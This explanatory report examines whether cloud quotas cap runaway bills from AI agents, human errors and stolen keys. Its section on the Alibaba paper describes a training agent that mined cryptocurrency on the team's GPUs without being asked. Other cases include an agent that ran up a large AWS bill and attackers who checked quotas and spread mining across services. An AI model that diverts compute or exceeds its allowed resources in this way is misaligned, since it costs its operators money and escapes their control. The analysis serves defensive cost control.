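The machines alone probably don't explain the bill. At the price assumed earlier for ordinary AWS machines, $0.20 an hour for four vCPUs, a set of five would cost $12 an hour, or $288 a day. The bill was almost 23 times as much. To spend that on machines, the agent would have had to run more than 5,400 vCPUs all day, which exceeds the 4,032 that Cloudsoft found in the account with the highest limit.

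Outgoing data could account for part of the difference. AWS charges by volume for data that leaves its network, called egress, and Lan Tian's post has a section headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic". Each machine had 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth, so five of them at full speed could send about 50 terabytes an hour. A low vCPU quota would have stopped the machines from starting, but vCPU quotas don't limit the traffic of machines they allow.

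AWS later cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. According to InfoQ, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might have chosen a smaller machine, but it would have had the same key and quota.

The evidence for a second agent case is much weaker. PulseAugur's *AWS Bedrock user hit with $30K bill from Claude AI agent loop*, an AI-written summary of a single source, attributes a $30,000 bill to an agent that kept calling itself while writing commercial software. The news headline it lists, from The Register in May 2026, mentions the invoice and Claude but not a loop. If the summary is right, the charges were for model calls, and an EC2 quota would not have applied.

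### Mining on GPUs that were already running

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper behind the news of the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, confirms that the agent used GPUs the team had already provisioned. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of traffic from the team's training servers, some of it typical of cryptomining. The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration mistake. But the alerts kept returning, and the researchers found that the alert times matched episodes in the training logs when the agent was calling tools and running code. Nobody had asked the agent to mine, and its tasks didn't require it.

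A provisioning quota can't detect an agent diverting GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, because a GPU uses the same amount of quota whatever software it runs. If the agent in the running example switched its four A100 machines from fine-tuning to mining, the account would still be using 384 vCPUs and the machines' hourly bill would stay the same, so the switch wouldn't trigger a usage alarm or a budget alert. The company would lose money because the training took longer or produced less.

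The paper reports neither the cost nor the number of episodes that involved mining. The agent was still in training and was being rewarded for completing tasks, so the case is better evidence that such behavior can occur than that it is common among agents in ordinary use.

### Mistakes by people

Expensive mistakes can go unnoticed for weeks or months, as they did at Amazon. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* summarizes internal discussions that the Financial Times reviewed. Amazon used Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. The system failed, went 860% over budget and ran for five months before anyone noticed the overspending. A financial auditing tool added $541,000 in unexpected costs, and a project to speed up deliveries added $134,000, which went unnoticed for more than two weeks.

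These overruns were probably human errors. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects*, they arose when teams switched tasks from conventional programming to AI models without proper spending controls. The reports don't describe an agent that decided to spend more. Amazon objected that critics were cherry-picking "small, isolated examples" and presenting them as normal.

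The author-matching project spent about $12,000 a day on average, and the 860% overrun implies an original budget of about $187,500. If that budget covered the same five months, the planned rate was $1,250 a day. A token quota set at ten times the planned rate, to leave room for busy periods, would not have prevented any of the overrun. A budget in dollars would have run out after about 16 days. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* points out that AWS sells tools for controlling such costs, so the company didn't lack the technology.

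*How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student's post on a Google developer forum, describes an £11,550 bill for a training run that the student expected to cost $150 to $200. Google's budget email arrived several hours after the student found the charge, and the console had shown no warning that the free credits were gone. Google later reduced the bill by three quarters, to £2,887.72, which was still 16 months of the student's disposable income.

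The post doesn't mention a quota, but the price suggests that a GPU quota didn't limit the job. The bill averaged almost £2,900 an hour over four hours, enough to rent more than 50 machines with eight H100s each at AWS's 2026 prices. A student's project is very unlikely to have had quota for over 400 GPUs. According to the post, the bill was due to the volume of tuning as well as GPU prices. Google may have charged by the amount of training data the job processed, in which case a quota on the student's own machines would have had no effect.

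### Stolen keys and hosted models

The $82,314 theft is the most widely reported of these cases, but most of its details come from the victim's Reddit post. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the victim's software company usually spent $180 a month on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that the company was a team of three developers in Mexico and that the theft took place between February 11 and 12. According to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), Google had not reduced the bill by March 5. The three articles do not independently confirm the account, and none of them gives the project's quota or explains how the thief got the key.

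If the victim's figures are right, the thief spent an average of $1,715 an hour, mostly on Gemini's image and text models. Any quota that applied still let a customer who usually spent $180 a month run up 457 times that amount in two days. In July, Google announced spending caps that cover the Gemini API. At the thief's average rate, spending would have reached a $500 monthly cap in less than 18 minutes, and a ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap would have added about $290.

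A tighter quota could have reduced the bill in a smaller case of theft or misuse. *Urgent*, another post on Google's developer forum, describes a project that normally cost $3 a month but ran up $4,897 in one day. Somebody had sent 1.65 million requests through one key at 75 a second, which would take about six hours. Each request cost about a third of a cent on average, so the project's normal bill would cover only about 1,000 requests a month, and its owner would hardly have noticed a limit of ten a minute. With that limit, the same traffic could have cost about $43 a day.

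The project's owner tightened the quotas afterwards, according to a reply in the thread. Another person in the thread reported losing $17,000 within hours to requests that peaked at 104 a second. The calculation for the smaller case assumes an average price per request, so a thief who sent longer requests could have spent more under the same limit.

A quota can also cover the wrong service. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* reports a bill of about $19,000 for Gemini calls made with a key that the customer had created for Google Maps in 2018. A quota on map requests wouldn't have counted those calls. The post attributes the charges to a flaw in Google's platform, but it gives only the customer's side of the dispute.

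Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described on LinkedIn how attackers took a three-person agency's access keys from an EC2 machine and spent $14,000 on Claude models in one day. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Its own application used Haiku, a cheap Claude model, and should have cost less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS no longer required customers to enable each model, a step that Sysdig had described in 2024 as a speed bump for attackers.

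The daily loss was less than a third of the $46,080 that Sysdig calculated for Claude 2, but this doesn't show whether the attackers reached a quota. They may have used different models, in fewer regions, for only part of the day.

Schmidt recommends blocking expensive machine types, which could have stopped the DN42 agent's launches. This would not have helped the agency, because the attackers didn't need to launch machines. A rule that allowed the agency's key to call only Haiku would have kept the attackers from using more expensive models, though they could still have called Haiku as often as the token quota allowed.

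### Attackers who looked up the quotas first

Intruders' own behavior is the clearest evidence that quotas limit what they can launch. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes attackers who used stolen credentials with broad permissions to mine cryptocurrency in several customers' accounts, starting on November 2, 2025. They looked up each account's EC2 quotas before launching anything, and their miners were running within ten minutes of first access.

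The attackers created 14 groups of machines that could each grow to 999, or almost 14,000 machines in all. Some groups used Spot machines, mainly types with GPUs or AI chips, and others used ordinary On-Demand machines. AWS says the attackers chose both to draw on both quotas. When the groups could grow no further, the attackers launched more machines directly to use up the rest of the instance quota.

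In these accounts, the quota stopped the attackers from launching more EC2 machines. Without it, they would have continued until they hit a capacity error or lost access. In a new account, the default quotas would have limited them to a few small ordinary machines in each region. In an older account with thousands of unused vCPUs in its quota, they could have used all of them, whether or not the owner had ever needed them.

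The attackers also ran miners on Fargate, which the quotas on EC2 machines didn't cover. One of AWS's sample requests is for ten Fargate tasks with 16 vCPUs each, which adds 160 vCPUs to those of the EC2 machines. The attackers also turned on a setting that stops anyone from deleting a machine until its owner turns the setting off, so the victims could have paid for longer while they cleaned up.

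A quota lookup alone would be a poor alarm, because a careful agent also checks its quota before a launch. AWS's post promotes its own detection service and doesn't include any customer's losses. The Hacker News (2025) coverage relies on a copy that Amazon shared before publication, so it isn't an independent source for the quota findings.

### Attackers who used services other than EC2

*AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2023) describes an earlier mining operation, which Sysdig named AMBERSQUID. The attackers used Amplify (a service for building web apps), CodeBuild (which compiles and tests software) and SageMaker, which customers seldom associate with renting machines, as well as Fargate and EC2. Brucato says that spreading the mining across these services let them avoid the approval AWS would have required for more resources if they had used EC2 alone.

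He estimates that a victim could be charged more than $10,000 a day, while his detailed simulation comes to $2,244. Both figures are estimates, not actual bills. He explains that the attackers could have used more regions and larger deployments, but he doesn't show how he reached the higher figure.

The simulation gives some idea of how much an EC2 quota would have helped. The first column shows Brucato's figures. The second is based on today's published defaults of 5 On-Demand and 5 Spot vCPUs in each region, and assumes that image-building machines count against the On-Demand quota.

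| Source of the cost | Simulated cost per day | With today's EC2 defaults |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 machines, launched in groups or to build machine images | $614 | $58 |
| Amplify | $576 | $576 |
| CodeBuild | $403 | $403 |
| Fargate | $345 | $345 |
| SageMaker | $306 | $306 |
| Total | $2,244 | $1,688 |

The default EC2 quotas would cut the cost of EC2 machines by 91% but the total cost by only 25%, so a company that checked only its EC2 quotas would have greatly overestimated its protection.

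The other services have limits too. The attackers' script used the Fargate quota in each region to decide how many tasks to request. Brucato assumes 30 tasks with two vCPUs each. The script did request 30 tasks when it found a quota of 30 vCPUs, but only 15 tasks of that size would fit, so his Fargate figure may be about double what it should be. Quotas limited this operation in several places, but no single quota capped its total computing power.

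An agent could spread its work the same way without bad intent. If it can't get an EC2 machine for a build, it might reasonably try CodeBuild next, and its use of the EC2 quota would not increase.

### Why published cases are a poor sample

Suppose 1,000 agents make the DN42 agent's mistake, and 950 of them work in accounts with the default Standard quota of 5 vCPUs. AWS refuses those launches, and the agents report an error or choose smaller machines. The other 50 work in accounts with large quotas and run up bills of several thousand dollars. People will later read only about some of those 50, and may conclude that quotas don't work, although quotas stopped 95% of the launches.

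Although the numbers are invented, the bias they illustrate is real, because a company has little reason to write about a machine that never started. Most forum posts about refused launches are complaints from people who wanted the machines. Nobody records how many of the refused launches would have been mistakes.

Large bills also get more publicity. An $82,314 bill for a company that usually pays $180 makes the news, while someone who loses $60 to a forgotten machine usually just pays. Victims seeking a refund also have a reason to publicize a large bill. Published cases are therefore weak evidence of the average loss and can't establish how often agents overspend. They also can't establish whether agents or thieves cost customers more, because news outlets may prefer one kind of story.

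Some of the largest figures have no documented case behind them. The American Bazaar repeats a claim from a post on X that a company spent $500 million on Claude in one month because nobody had set limits, but the post, as quoted, doesn't name the company. A story about a "1.6 million dollar weekend" also seems to lack a named customer or a published bill, so it remains unverified. Surveys by consultancies and companies that sell cost controls are also weak evidence, because their publishers benefit from alarming answers and a respondent's recollection of a runaway agent can't be checked against a bill.

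Cloud providers have better data on whether quotas limited runaway bills. AWS could count the launches it refused with VcpuLimitExceeded and work out what the requested machines would have cost per hour. It would have to remove repeated attempts, and it still couldn't tell which launches customers would have regretted. A company can do the same with its own CloudTrail records, and it can ask its engineers whether they wanted the machines.
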